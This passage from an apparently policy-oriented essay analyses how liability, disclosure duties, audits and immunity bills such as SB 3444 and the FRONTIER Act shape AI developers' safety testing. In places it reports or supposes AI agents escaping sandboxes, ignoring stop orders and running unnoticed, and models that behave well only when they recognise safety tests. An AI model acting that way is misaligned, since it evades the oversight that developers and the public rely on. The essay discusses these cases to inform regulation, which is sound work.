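(These figures leave out the cost of the test. The poorer developer loses only $10 million in the second row because after a bad result it would skip the precaution and accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything.)

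American courts can hold a company responsible for what it failed to find out. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver, which could have picked up storm warnings. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. A court could treat a developer that skipped a cheap safety test in the same way. However, experts may disagree about what an AI test would have shown, while everyone knew what the crew would have heard on the radio.

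Knowing about a risk can also hurt a company in court, because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and a memo describing the risk is good evidence that the company ignored it. Strict liability does not ensure that managers act on what they learn, either. Japanese law made nuclear operators strictly liable without any limit, yet research cited by Kierans and colleagues found that Japan's governance of nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The Fukushima plant's operator had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could reach the plant, but it had not raised the plant's defences when one came.

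### What lawsuits uncover

Lawsuits are better at revealing knowledge that a company already has. In discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony, a plaintiff can obtain internal papers that the company never expected outsiders to read.

The tobacco litigation is the classic example. Minnesota and a health insurer sued the main cigarette makers in 1994, and by the time the case settled in 1998 the companies had produced about 35 million pages of internal documents. The papers showed how much the companies had known about addiction and disease while publicly denying both. The companies had routed some of their research through lawyers so that they could claim privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer secret. The court ordered the release of tens of thousands of documents the companies had claimed were privileged, after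 finding evidence that they had used privilege to further a fraud.

A disclosure rule probably would not have produced the same documents, because the people writing it would have had to know what to ask for. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) lists other lawsuits over risks that companies allegedly failed to disclose, involving the painkiller Vioxx, Guidant's medical devices and Ford's cars.

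But Minnesota sued more than forty years after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and millions of smokers had died by then. Discovery after an AI catastrophe would also come too late to prevent it. A warning incident could lead to discovery earlier, but only if it gave someone a legal claim that survived the developer's first attempts to have it dismissed.

Settlements can make the evidence secret again. A company will pay a plaintiff extra for secrecy if the documents would help other victims sue, and most individual plaintiffs have good reason to take the money. Polinsky and Shavell cite earlier work on this incentive by the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum. Minnesota's settlement was unusual because it put the documents in a public archive. A state can insist on publication more easily than an injured person who needs money for treatment.

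California's lawsuit against OpenAI is promising for the same reason. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand records about OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the Hugging Face break-in, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine. The court may keep some of these records confidential.

### What lawyers keep out of the record

A company that expects discovery can avoid creating documents that it would have to hand over. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where lawyers often run the investigation after an attack and hire the technical investigators themselves, hoping that privilege will cover the findings.

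A court ruling in 2020 set back that hope. Schwarcz and colleagues recount that after a hacker stole the personal data of 100 million Capital One customers, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant under a contract meant to keep its findings out of any lawsuit. Mandiant wrote a thorough report on which defences had failed, and the court ordered the bank to hand it over.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines the effects of legal privilege through 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage a written final report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer had obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, but now did so in at most 25%. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked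 for a formal report less than 5% of the time, because writing one would mean having to "document all the screw ups".

When investigators did write a report, the lawyers often edited it. Several lawyers wanted no written recommendations, because a client that carried out three out of nine would look negligent if one of the other six could have stopped the next attack. Investigators said that spoken advice was a poor substitute because employees leave, technical staff can't use an unwritten recommendation to argue for a bigger budget, and nobody can read out a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the victim's security had been good, so the worst failures, from which others could learn the most, were the least likely to be recorded in writing.

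The sample was not random, so the study cannot show how common each practice is across the industry. The researchers also relied on notes, because early conversations suggested that recording would put people off. They sent their findings to everyone they had interviewed, and the replies led only to minor changes.

The interviews give less support to the fear that liability stops companies from looking for problems in advance. Courts rarely extend privilege to routine security tests, so plaintiffs can use a bad result against the company later. Some lawyers had alarming assessments toned down, and one told a security firm to leave its report as a draft. But most interviewees thought that legal risk seldom stopped companies from testing, because the benefits of better security were much larger. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because a developer that tests for catastrophic risk is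 mostly protecting other people rather than itself, as a company does when it tests its defences against hackers.

Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability, because the developer can use it to prove that it took care. That is probably true, but it also gives careful developers more reason than careless ones to keep records. Cybersecurity lawyers seem to have followed the same logic when choosing which attacks to document.

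### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A company that must disclose whatever it finds may decide to investigate less. Polinsky and Shavell modeled this problem mathematically, assuming that each company sells a product whose danger to customers is unknown until the company pays for a test.

In a simple example of the model, a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. It would earn $25 million if customers knew it was safe, $9 million if they knew it was dangerous, and $16 million if they knew nobody had tested it.

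- If disclosure is compulsory, a company that tests earns $17 million on average, and one that doesn't earns $16 million. The test is worth $1 million.
- If disclosure is voluntary, the company can publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. Customers distrust silence, but they cannot tell a company with something to hide from one that never tested. Suppose a silent company earns $12 million. Testing then brings in $18.5 million on average, against $12 million without it, so the test is worth $6.5 million.

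A company that can keep a bad result private has more reason to test, partly because the result does it less damage and partly because customers suspect an untested company of hiding something. With demand like that in the example, the information is worth $2 million to society if everyone can use it, so a test costing $1.5 million would be worth running. But a company that had to publish the result would skip the test.

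Compulsory disclosure leaves customers better informed about any given result, but companies produce fewer results than they would if disclosure were voluntary. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple way to tell which is better in a particular case.

Liability changes the outcome only if it is strict. Under negligence, each company in the model takes exactly the care that courts require, so it never owes anything. Under strict liability, customers know they will be fully compensated for any harm, so they have no reason to read disclosures. A bad test result therefore doesn't drive customers away, so a duty to publish it doesn't discourage testing. The company still wants the information because it needs to know its future costs to set a price. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, by Daughety and Reinganum, likewise found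 that the choice between compulsory disclosure and relying on liability depends on whether the company must pay for a substantial part of the harm.

This model's reassuring result for strict liability doesn't apply to catastrophic AI risk, because the victims would mostly be strangers rather than customers and no developer could compensate them in full. The model also assumes that each company chooses its level of care before learning how dangerous its product is, so information can change prices and purchases but not precautions. Yet better precautions are the main reason anyone wants AI developers to test.

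Despite these differences, a duty to publish results probably still discourages testing. If publishing a bad result would cost the developer 1% of its sales, or $200 million of profit, a test with a 20% chance of a bad result carries an expected loss of $40 million. But voluntary disclosure may not encourage testing as it does in the model, where companies test because they hope to win customers with good news. Few customers choose a chatbot for its low chance of causing a catastrophe. The model therefore supports adding a duty to test more strongly than it supports letting developers withhold bad results.

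### Duties to test, audits and incident reports

Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would have no drawback if the government could fully control how much companies tested. Existing testing rules give it much less control than that. American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

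An AI testing duty could easily have the same kind of gaps. A compulsory test of whether a model can help someone make a known pathogen would not show whether an agent will escape from its sandbox. Regulators can improve a brake test by comparing it with records of bicycle crashes, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with AI test scores, so a poor test could remain in use for years. European law avoids some of this problem because it requires testing without specifying the exact tests.

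An audit can check the results that a developer shows the auditor, but it is less likely to uncover a test that the developer abandoned when early results looked bad. Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors cannot discover whether a company knows something it would rather hide, but that the state sometimes can, by compelling people to testify under oath. If they are right, audits will work much better when backed by a regulator with that power.

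Incident reports depend less on the developer's willingness to test, because an AI agent may escape whether or not anyone was looking for the danger. But the developer still has to notice the escape, and a duty to report gives it a reason to monitor less closely. A rule could counter this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring or by penalising developers that miss incidents they should have caught.

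All these duties have an advantage over lawsuits when a danger has no history of losses, because they can produce information before anyone is hurt. But the developer usually controls the evidence, and some of the most important evidence of 2026 never reached the public.

### METR's view inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR, the nonprofit that also investigated OpenAI's rogue agents, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This matters for catastrophic risk because faster progress leaves less time to find each new model's dangers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing power, staffing and test scores. METR took no payment, though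 Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

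METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything is missing. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts who might have read it differently cannot examine it.

A second review shows more clearly what an outside checker can add. Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated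 a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so a ban on false statements would probably not have caught the problem. Yet the difference mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

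METR's reviews of other company reports have been mixed. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that report also drew heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

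This kind of checking is possible at more than one company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without humans knowing. But all of this work depended on the companies' consent, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to give it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Like discovery, a subpoena does not need the company's consent, but unlike discovery, it does not require an injured plaintiff.

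### Tests that a model can recognise

Even complete and honest test results can make a model look safer than it is if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. The most capable models often recognise safety tests, and their written reasoning sometimes includes a comment that the situation looks artificial.

Suppose a model would sabotage 2% of real tasks of some kind, but it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. It will then fail only 0.2% of the tests. A developer that publishes this figure will understate the danger tenfold without making a false statement, so neither an audit of the figure nor a penalty for false statements will correct the problem. Outsiders also need to know how often the model seemed to recognise the tests, though that count will miss cases in which the model recognised a test without saying so.

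Records of how models behave in real work suffer less from this problem. That is a reason to value incident reports and internal monitoring above test scores, and it favours discovery, which can reach the raw logs. But these records only cover dangers that have begun to appear. For a model that might attempt something disastrous once, when it has the opportunity, tests may be the only evidence available beforehand.

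### Telling the government in confidence

Some of the most useful information is unsafe to publish. Details of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help a terrorist, and a description of a weakness in a developer's security could help a thief steal the model. Protecting trade secrets is a more suspect reason for secrecy, since it protects the company's profits. But Anthropic's justification to METR is partly about safety, because a method that speeds up AI research could make the race between developers faster and more dangerous. A company can also cite safety or trade secrets to hide something embarrassing, and only someone who has seen the withheld information can tell.

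One compromise is to report the sensitive material to the government in confidence, as the American state laws and European law already require for some of it. Confidentiality also helps with the problem Polinsky and Shavell identified, because a bad result that only officials see will not drive customers away.

Developers may still worry that plaintiffs will obtain what they tell the government. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, courts disagree about whether a company that shows privileged material to a regulator loses the right to withhold it from private plaintiffs. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 federal law, reporting a covered attack to the government does not waive privilege. A similar clause for AI would remove one reason for developers to tell regulators as little as possible.

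Schwarcz and colleagues go further and propose protecting the materials that investigators produce after a cyberattack even when no lawyer is involved, so that companies could write down what went wrong and learn from it. In return, companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. For an escaped AI agent, this might mean that engineers could discuss their mistakes freely in writing, but the developer would have to hand over the agent's activity logs and a timeline of its own response. Plaintiffs would lose access to the engineers' frank memos but gain facts that the developer might otherwise never have recorded.

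Secrecy also has drawbacks, because other developers cannot learn from a failure they never hear about, and the public cannot judge whether officials responded sensibly. Schwarcz and Wolff want compulsory reporting partly so that governments and insurers can learn which safeguards work. A confidential database would serve this purpose only if the government shared its main lessons, without the dangerous details.

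Confidentiality also doesn't fully restore the incentive to test. If officials respond to a bad result by ordering the $200 million precaution, a test with a 20% chance of a bad result again costs the developer $40 million on average. Officials could remove that cost by promising never to act on the results, but they would then lose most of their reason for wanting the results. A government that intends to act on what it learns therefore has to require developers to test, and it needs enough experts of its own to tell whether they tested properly.

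## Using both: evidence for courts, penalties for false reports, and immunity deals

A carmaker must meet federal safety standards, and it can still face a lawsuit when one of its cars injures somebody. Most dangerous industries are subject to both regulation and liability. Economists have studied when the combination works better than either one alone, and their results can help evaluate the combinations that legislators have proposed for AI.

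### Two imperfect rules

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, also from 1984, considers companies that differ in how much harm they might cause. A regulator who cannot see the differences has to set one standard for everyone, which will be too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Liability varies with the harm each company might cause, but it deters too little, because a company may be unable to pay or may never be sued. Shavell shows that using both can be better than using either one, and that the regulator should then set a lower standard than it would without liability. The standard makes companies that would otherwise take very little care take more, and liability gives the more dangerous ones a reason to exceed it.

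Suppose two developers could each cause a trillion-dollar accident, one with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other with a chance of 1 in 10,000. Each knows its own risk, but the regulator cannot tell which is which. A $200 million precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year at the first developer and $50 million at the second. A regulator acting alone would require it of both, because together they would spend $400 million to prevent $550 million of harm, even though most of the safer developer's spending would be wasted. If liability worked well, the regulator could drop the requirement and the more dangerous developer would buy the precaution voluntarily. Under strict liability, however, that developer would buy it only if it had more than $400 billion to lose. If it has only $50 billion, the regulator must keep the requirement.

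Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, address a different weakness, which is that companies don't know exactly how much care a court will demand, so they may take too little or too much. A regulatory minimum corrects the problem of too little care. The paper concludes that this minimum should be below the level of care that is best for society, because fear of lawsuits will lead companies to exceed the minimum. AI developers face a lot of this uncertainty because there are few precedents for what a court would expect of them.

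In both models, a company that meets the standard must remain open to lawsuits. If legislators set a low standard because they expect liability to encourage further precautions, but then let compliance excuse the company from liability, the company is held only to the low standard. American courts generally avoid this mistake by treating compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care but not proof of it.

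Unlike a safety standard, a disclosure rule sets no minimum level of care. It mainly affects lawsuits by improving the victims' chance of winning. If disclosure raised that chance from 40% to 80% under strict liability, the precaution would be worth $400 million a year instead of $200 million to a developer that could pay $1 trillion, and $20 million instead of $10 million to a developer with $50 billion. Disclosure therefore multiplies the incentive that liability already provides, which achieves little when that incentive is very small. A safety standard would make both developers take the precaution.

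### Evidence for courts, insurers and customers

Published frameworks can help a court decide what counts as reasonable care. If most leading developers write that they watch their agents around the clock during hacking tests, a plaintiff can present this as industry custom and ask why the defendant did not do the same. A developer's own framework is also useful evidence, since courts often let juries consider a company's internal rules. But courts do not treat every departure from those rules as negligence, because that would penalise companies for setting themselves high standards. Where a state law requires the developer to follow its framework, the plaintiff can also argue that the departure broke the law.

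The same documents can help the defendant. Weil and Arnold point out that companies can already argue that following recommended practices is evidence of reasonable care. If every developer publishes a weak framework, industry custom will be weak too, and a careless developer's conduct will look normal by that standard.

Reports on new models can show what a company knew and when, which makes it harder for the company to argue that later misuse was unforeseeable. Published reports may also give plaintiffs enough specific facts to keep a court from dismissing their complaint. Plaintiffs cannot demand the company's internal papers until the complaint survives that stage.

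Incident reports could give insurers some of the data they lack. But Weil and Arnold warn that insurance depends on liability, because a company that will never have to pay damages has no reason to buy it. Making insurance compulsory doesn't solve this. If a safe harbour excused the developer in the running example from paying for catastrophes, its insurer would expect to pay nothing, so the premium would be the same whether or not the developer took the precaution.

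Better information also helps companies decide by contract who should deal with a danger. Suppose a power company wants to use an AI agent, and the developer's report discloses that the agent sometimes ignores orders to stop. The power company could install a manual switch for $1 million, or the developer could retrain the model for $10 million, and either measure would prevent $20 million of expected harm. The companies can then agree that the power company will install the switch and bear the liability in return for a lower price. Without the report, the power company might accept liability for a danger it didn't know about.

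Weil and Arnold would let developers, users and the companies in between divide liability this way as they please, which would also reduce litigation. They make an exception for harm to third parties, such as households that lose electricity. The two companies can agree on which of them pays, but they should not be able to reduce what the households can claim.

### Liability for false statements

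Liability can also make disclosures more truthful. The $1 million maximum penalty in California's SB 53 is too small to deter a large developer from lying, but investors can claim much more. An American company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement, usually Form S-1, that describes its business and main risks. If the document contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements made elsewhere, such as in a safety report, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

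Anthropic's amended S-1 of 10 November 2026 shows how safety information can enter a securities filing. The company stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In its public risk report in August, it had said only that the speed-up was below a factor of two. The risk of investor lawsuits may have encouraged the plainer statement, but METR had published its own estimate five days before the filing, so it is hard to know which mattered more.

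Suppose the developer in the running example sells $20 billion of new shares and falsely states in its S-1 that it takes the $200 million precaution. If revealing the truth would halve the share price, the buyers could claim up to $10 billion. If the chance of exposure were above 2% a year, the expected cost of lying would then exceed the cost of the precaution. But the developer could more cheaply avoid the securities penalty for a false statement by admitting that it does not take the precaution, which would leave the danger unchanged.

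It also protects investors rather than victims. A risk to strangers matters in these lawsuits only as much as it would affect the share price, and shares cannot lose more than their whole value, however large the accident. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague reassurances such as "We take safety seriously," because they are too general to prove false.

### The incentive to write less

Developers have a second reason to keep their frameworks vague, which is that anything they publish may help a future plaintiff. Suppose a developer skips a precaution, and victims could prove negligence in 40% of cases if its framework were vague but in 80% if the framework had promised the precaution. With $50 billion at stake and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, the promise costs the developer another $20 million a year in expected damages. The developer can avoid that cost by having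 a lawyer delete the promise. Cybersecurity lawyers already keep frank findings out of written reports for this reason, even though those reports aren't meant for the public.

Legislators can counter this by requiring developers to disclose specific facts, such as which tests they ran and how many their model failed. They could also limit how plaintiffs use certain documents. American evidence law has long done this for repairs. If a landlord fixes a broken stair after a tenant falls, the tenant generally cannot use the repair to prove that the landlord was negligent, because landlords might otherwise leave stairs broken. The tenant can still use photographs of the stair. A similar rule for AI would keep a compulsory incident report out of court but leave the activity logs and emails available to plaintiffs.

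### Immunity in Illinois's SB 3444

Illinois considered a much larger concession. In February 2026 state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, which would exempt frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" if they published certain documents (PPC Land, 2026).

The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations or $100 million of computing power to train.

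The developer kept its immunity unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so victims of mere negligence would have received nothing. In return, before releasing a model, it had to publish two documents:

- A safety and security protocol, with a summary of its tests, risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of model weights, monitoring after release, and method for deciding when a model needs a new assessment.
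- A transparency report, summarising the results of its safety assessments and what it had done about the risks it found.

It could redact both to protect trade secrets or security. It needed a new protocol only for a model that it reasonably expected to differ materially from one it had already assessed.

A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements, by complying with a substantially similar framework in another state, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate its models and publish information about the results. Developers could therefore gain immunity with very little extra work. Large developers already had to publish a framework and model reports in California, so Illinois might have excused them from liability in return for documents they were publishing anyway. The European requirements were more demanding, but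 they already bound developers that offered their models in the EU.

Under the threshold, a developer could have owed more for causing less damage. If its carelessness let an agent escape and destroy $900 million of equipment, it could owe the full $900 million, but if the damage reached $1 billion, it would owe nothing. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $1.2 billion to $900 million could therefore have raised the developer's liability from nothing to $900 million.

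OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, testified that federal rules were essential to avoid inconsistent state requirements, and that state laws could help if they moved towards a common federal system. This is a reasonable argument for uniform rules, but it does not explain the immunity, because Illinois could have copied California's disclosure duties without excusing anyone from paying damages.

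Anthropic opposed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's state government relations, as calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates a little, because developers would still have been liable for recklessness and for smaller accidents. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required published safety and child protection plans and an incident reporting system. It would also have made developers liable for serious harm to children.

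Legal scholars mostly criticised the recklessness standard. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, and that it would be very hard to prove that a company intentionally caused harm through AI. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. The public seems to agree. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, an advocacy group, said 90% of people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though the poll question left out what the companies would give in return.

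By April, Cunningham thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping relief from liability. According to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, and that was still its last recorded action in July. The legislature instead passed SB 315, the disclosure and audit law.

### What publication would have to achieve

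The bill's failure does not show whether a similar exchange could work elsewhere. In the running example, strict liability makes the $200 million precaution worth $25 million a year to the developer, and immunity removes that incentive. The developer would not have bought that precaution anyway, so immunity matters more for cheaper ones. For example, a measure that halved the risk for $20 million a year would be worth buying under strict liability but not once the developer had immunity.

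To compensate, publication must create at least as much pressure as the immunity removes. Admitting that it lacked a precaution would have to cost the developer at least $50 million of sales a year, or 0.125% of its total, to replace $25 million of profit. The documents would also have to be specific enough to reveal the missing precaution and contain something the developer was not already publishing. SB 3444 required only summaries and allowed redactions, and Munis reports that it had no way to enforce the safety plan.

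The exchange looks worse for accidents the developer could afford to pay for. Suppose it has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the precaution is worth $50 million a year to the developer, which equals its value to society. Under immunity, it would be worth nothing to the developer. SB 3444's immunity would have started at $1 billion, so it would have covered the whole range from $1 billion to $50 billion, where this developer can pay and the threat of damages works well. Immunity would also remove the largest incentives from the wealthiest companies. A developer that could pay $1 trillion would lose its full $500 million incentive to take the $200 million precaution, and it would take a 2.5% loss of sales to replace that incentive.

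The best argument for immunity is that it might make companies more candid. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that could in principle encourage companies to be fully open, so that auditors and others can prevent harm. (The stick is ordinary tort liability, and the net is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault.) SB 3444 probably wouldn't have made companies much more candid, because victims of smaller accidents could still have sued and used the same documents, so lawyers would have had nearly as much reason as before to keep them vague.

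Immunity can also keep information from coming out. Under SB 3444, victims suing over a catastrophe would have had to allege recklessness in enough detail to satisfy a judge. But the best evidence of recklessness would usually be in internal documents, which victims could see only after the judge let the case proceed.

Weil and Arnold object to any broad safe harbour based on transparency and outside verification. They consider it historically unusual to remove liability in return for such light duties. They also argue that companies would have much less reason to take precautions the safe harbour did not list, which is a serious drawback when nobody yet knows which precautions work best. Weil made a related point to Politico about nuclear power, where the government limits what operators owe but also regulates them closely. Experts broadly know which rules prevent nuclear accidents but have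 no comparable agreement about AI.

### Narrower protections

Aviation offers a more limited form of immunity. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a confidential system run by NASA. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns, and it has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator generally will not fine or suspend a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and it does not excuse an airline from paying passengers injured in a crash.

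An AI version could let developers report escaped agents to a body that would not prosecute the developers, while victims would keep their right to sue. The analogy is weaker on motives, because a pilot is on board and wants to land safely whatever the penalties, while an AI developer bears little of the harm it might do to strangers. It would therefore be safer to protect only the report itself.

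Congress has used this kind of limited protection in cybersecurity, where companies receive some protection from liability for sharing information about threats. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House's draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have extended these protections, which were due to expire.

Dean Ball has proposed a broader safe harbour tied to outside certification. A government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards, and developers could choose to be certified by one. The organisation would audit each developer yearly, and certified developers would not be liable when customers misused their models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdrew its approval. They would remain liable for the conduct of their own models, for example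 if one escaped during a test and defrauded people.

Ball suggests that the protection could apply only to harm below some limit, such as $500 million, with weaker protection or none above it. This is nearly the reverse of SB 3444 and makes more sense, because it keeps the threat of damages for the worst accidents.

A developer will accept a voluntary bargain of this kind only if the immunity is worth at least as much to it as the required precautions cost. Suppose a customer's misuse would cause the trillion-dollar accident. Without the precaution, the developer with $50 billion expects to pay at most $50 million a year in damages, so it would refuse a certificate that required the $200 million precaution and protected it only from those damages. It would accept if the certificate also protected it from lawsuits over everyday misuse that cost it another $200 million a year. The victims of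 everyday misuse would then, in effect, fund the precaution by losing their claims.

Competition between certifiers is another concern, since developers will prefer the least demanding one. Ball answers that the government could revoke a lax certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Officials might hesitate, because this would punish careful developers along with careless ones. A more usable threat would be to require certifiers to put up money that they would lose after a failure.

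California's SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, began in 2025 as a bill that would have given a legal defence to developers certified by state-approved private bodies. Even without such a defence, a developer could show a jury its certificate as evidence that it had been careful.

A presumption of care is weaker than a safe harbour. If a developer met certain conditions, the court assumes it took reasonable care, but the plaintiff can rebut this with evidence. In a negligence case the plaintiff has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption may change little unless the law requires unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

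The next table compares these protections under negligence, assuming that victims could normally prove 40% of their cases and that a presumption of care would reduce this to 30%.

| Protection | Yearly value of the precaution to a developer that could pay $1 trillion | Yearly value to a developer with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | $20 million |
| Presumption of care | $300 million | $15 million |
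| Safe harbour that requires the precaution | $400 million | $20 million |
| Safe harbour that does not require it | $0 | $0 |
| Immunity for publishing documents, as in SB 3444 | $0 | $0 |

A safe harbour that requires the right precaution preserves the incentive to take it, because negligence law would also excuse a developer that did. The safe harbour gives the developer certainty, but it works only if the certifier knows which precautions to require. No protection in the table brings the poorer developer close to spending $200 million.

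### The dispute over a "liability shield"

The idea of excusing AI companies from liability reached national politics in September 2026, in a rather confused form. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called on developers to slow down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could coordinate a slowdown. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint promise to delay new models could violate it. Some senators had already tried to add such an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

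*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the request as one for a "liability shield" and accused the companies of making it while warning about a 10% chance of extinction. Bessent said the government would not absolve them of responsibility and that they could slow down whenever they wanted.

This is a good reply to a company that wants to avoid paying its victims, but an antitrust exemption would not let it do that. A developer whose agent wiped a hospital's records would owe the hospital the same amount with or without the exemption. The administration's other complaint, that the companies were "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from competition, is more relevant. Companies legally allowed to agree to delay their models might also agree to keep prices high. Limiting the exemption to safety agreements approved by a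 regulator would reduce that danger. This narrower exemption could also strengthen liability, since Friedman's plan for sharing liability among developers relies on them being free to agree on safety practices.

### Federal bills that combine the two

Legislators in both houses of Congress have also drafted bills that would set national duties for frontier developers and limit state law. The wording of those limits matters because a federal law that overrides state tort claims can give developers immunity even if the text never mentions immunity.

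House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the June draft. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that it would have required audits twice a year by licensed verification organisations and shielded those organisations from liability. Without that shield, few organisations might be willing to certify a company that could cause a trillion-dollar accident, but a verifier that can never be sued also has less reason to be careful.

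In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is mainly a disclosure bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists duties like those in the state laws, including a yearly audit like the one in Illinois. Several of the duties are stronger than the states' versions. A new official at the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count.

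The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day. A developer that promised the $200 million precaution and skipped it for a year could owe $365 million, so keeping the promise would be cheaper if the government enforced the law fully. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require the largest developers to have a licensed organisation judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The organisation could not make materially misleading statements in its reports. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer did not carry out. This gives the organisation a reason to put criticism in writing, which lawyers managing the response to a cyberattack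 don't have.

But the bill's test of adequacy is lenient, because a developer passes if its model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. The developer in the running example earns $20 billion a year from models that cause $1 billion of expected harm, so it would pass without taking the precaution. A negligence court would ask whether the precaution itself was worth its cost, and would find that it was. The FRONTIER Act therefore needs tort law to supply the stricter test, a combination much like the one Shavell's model supports.

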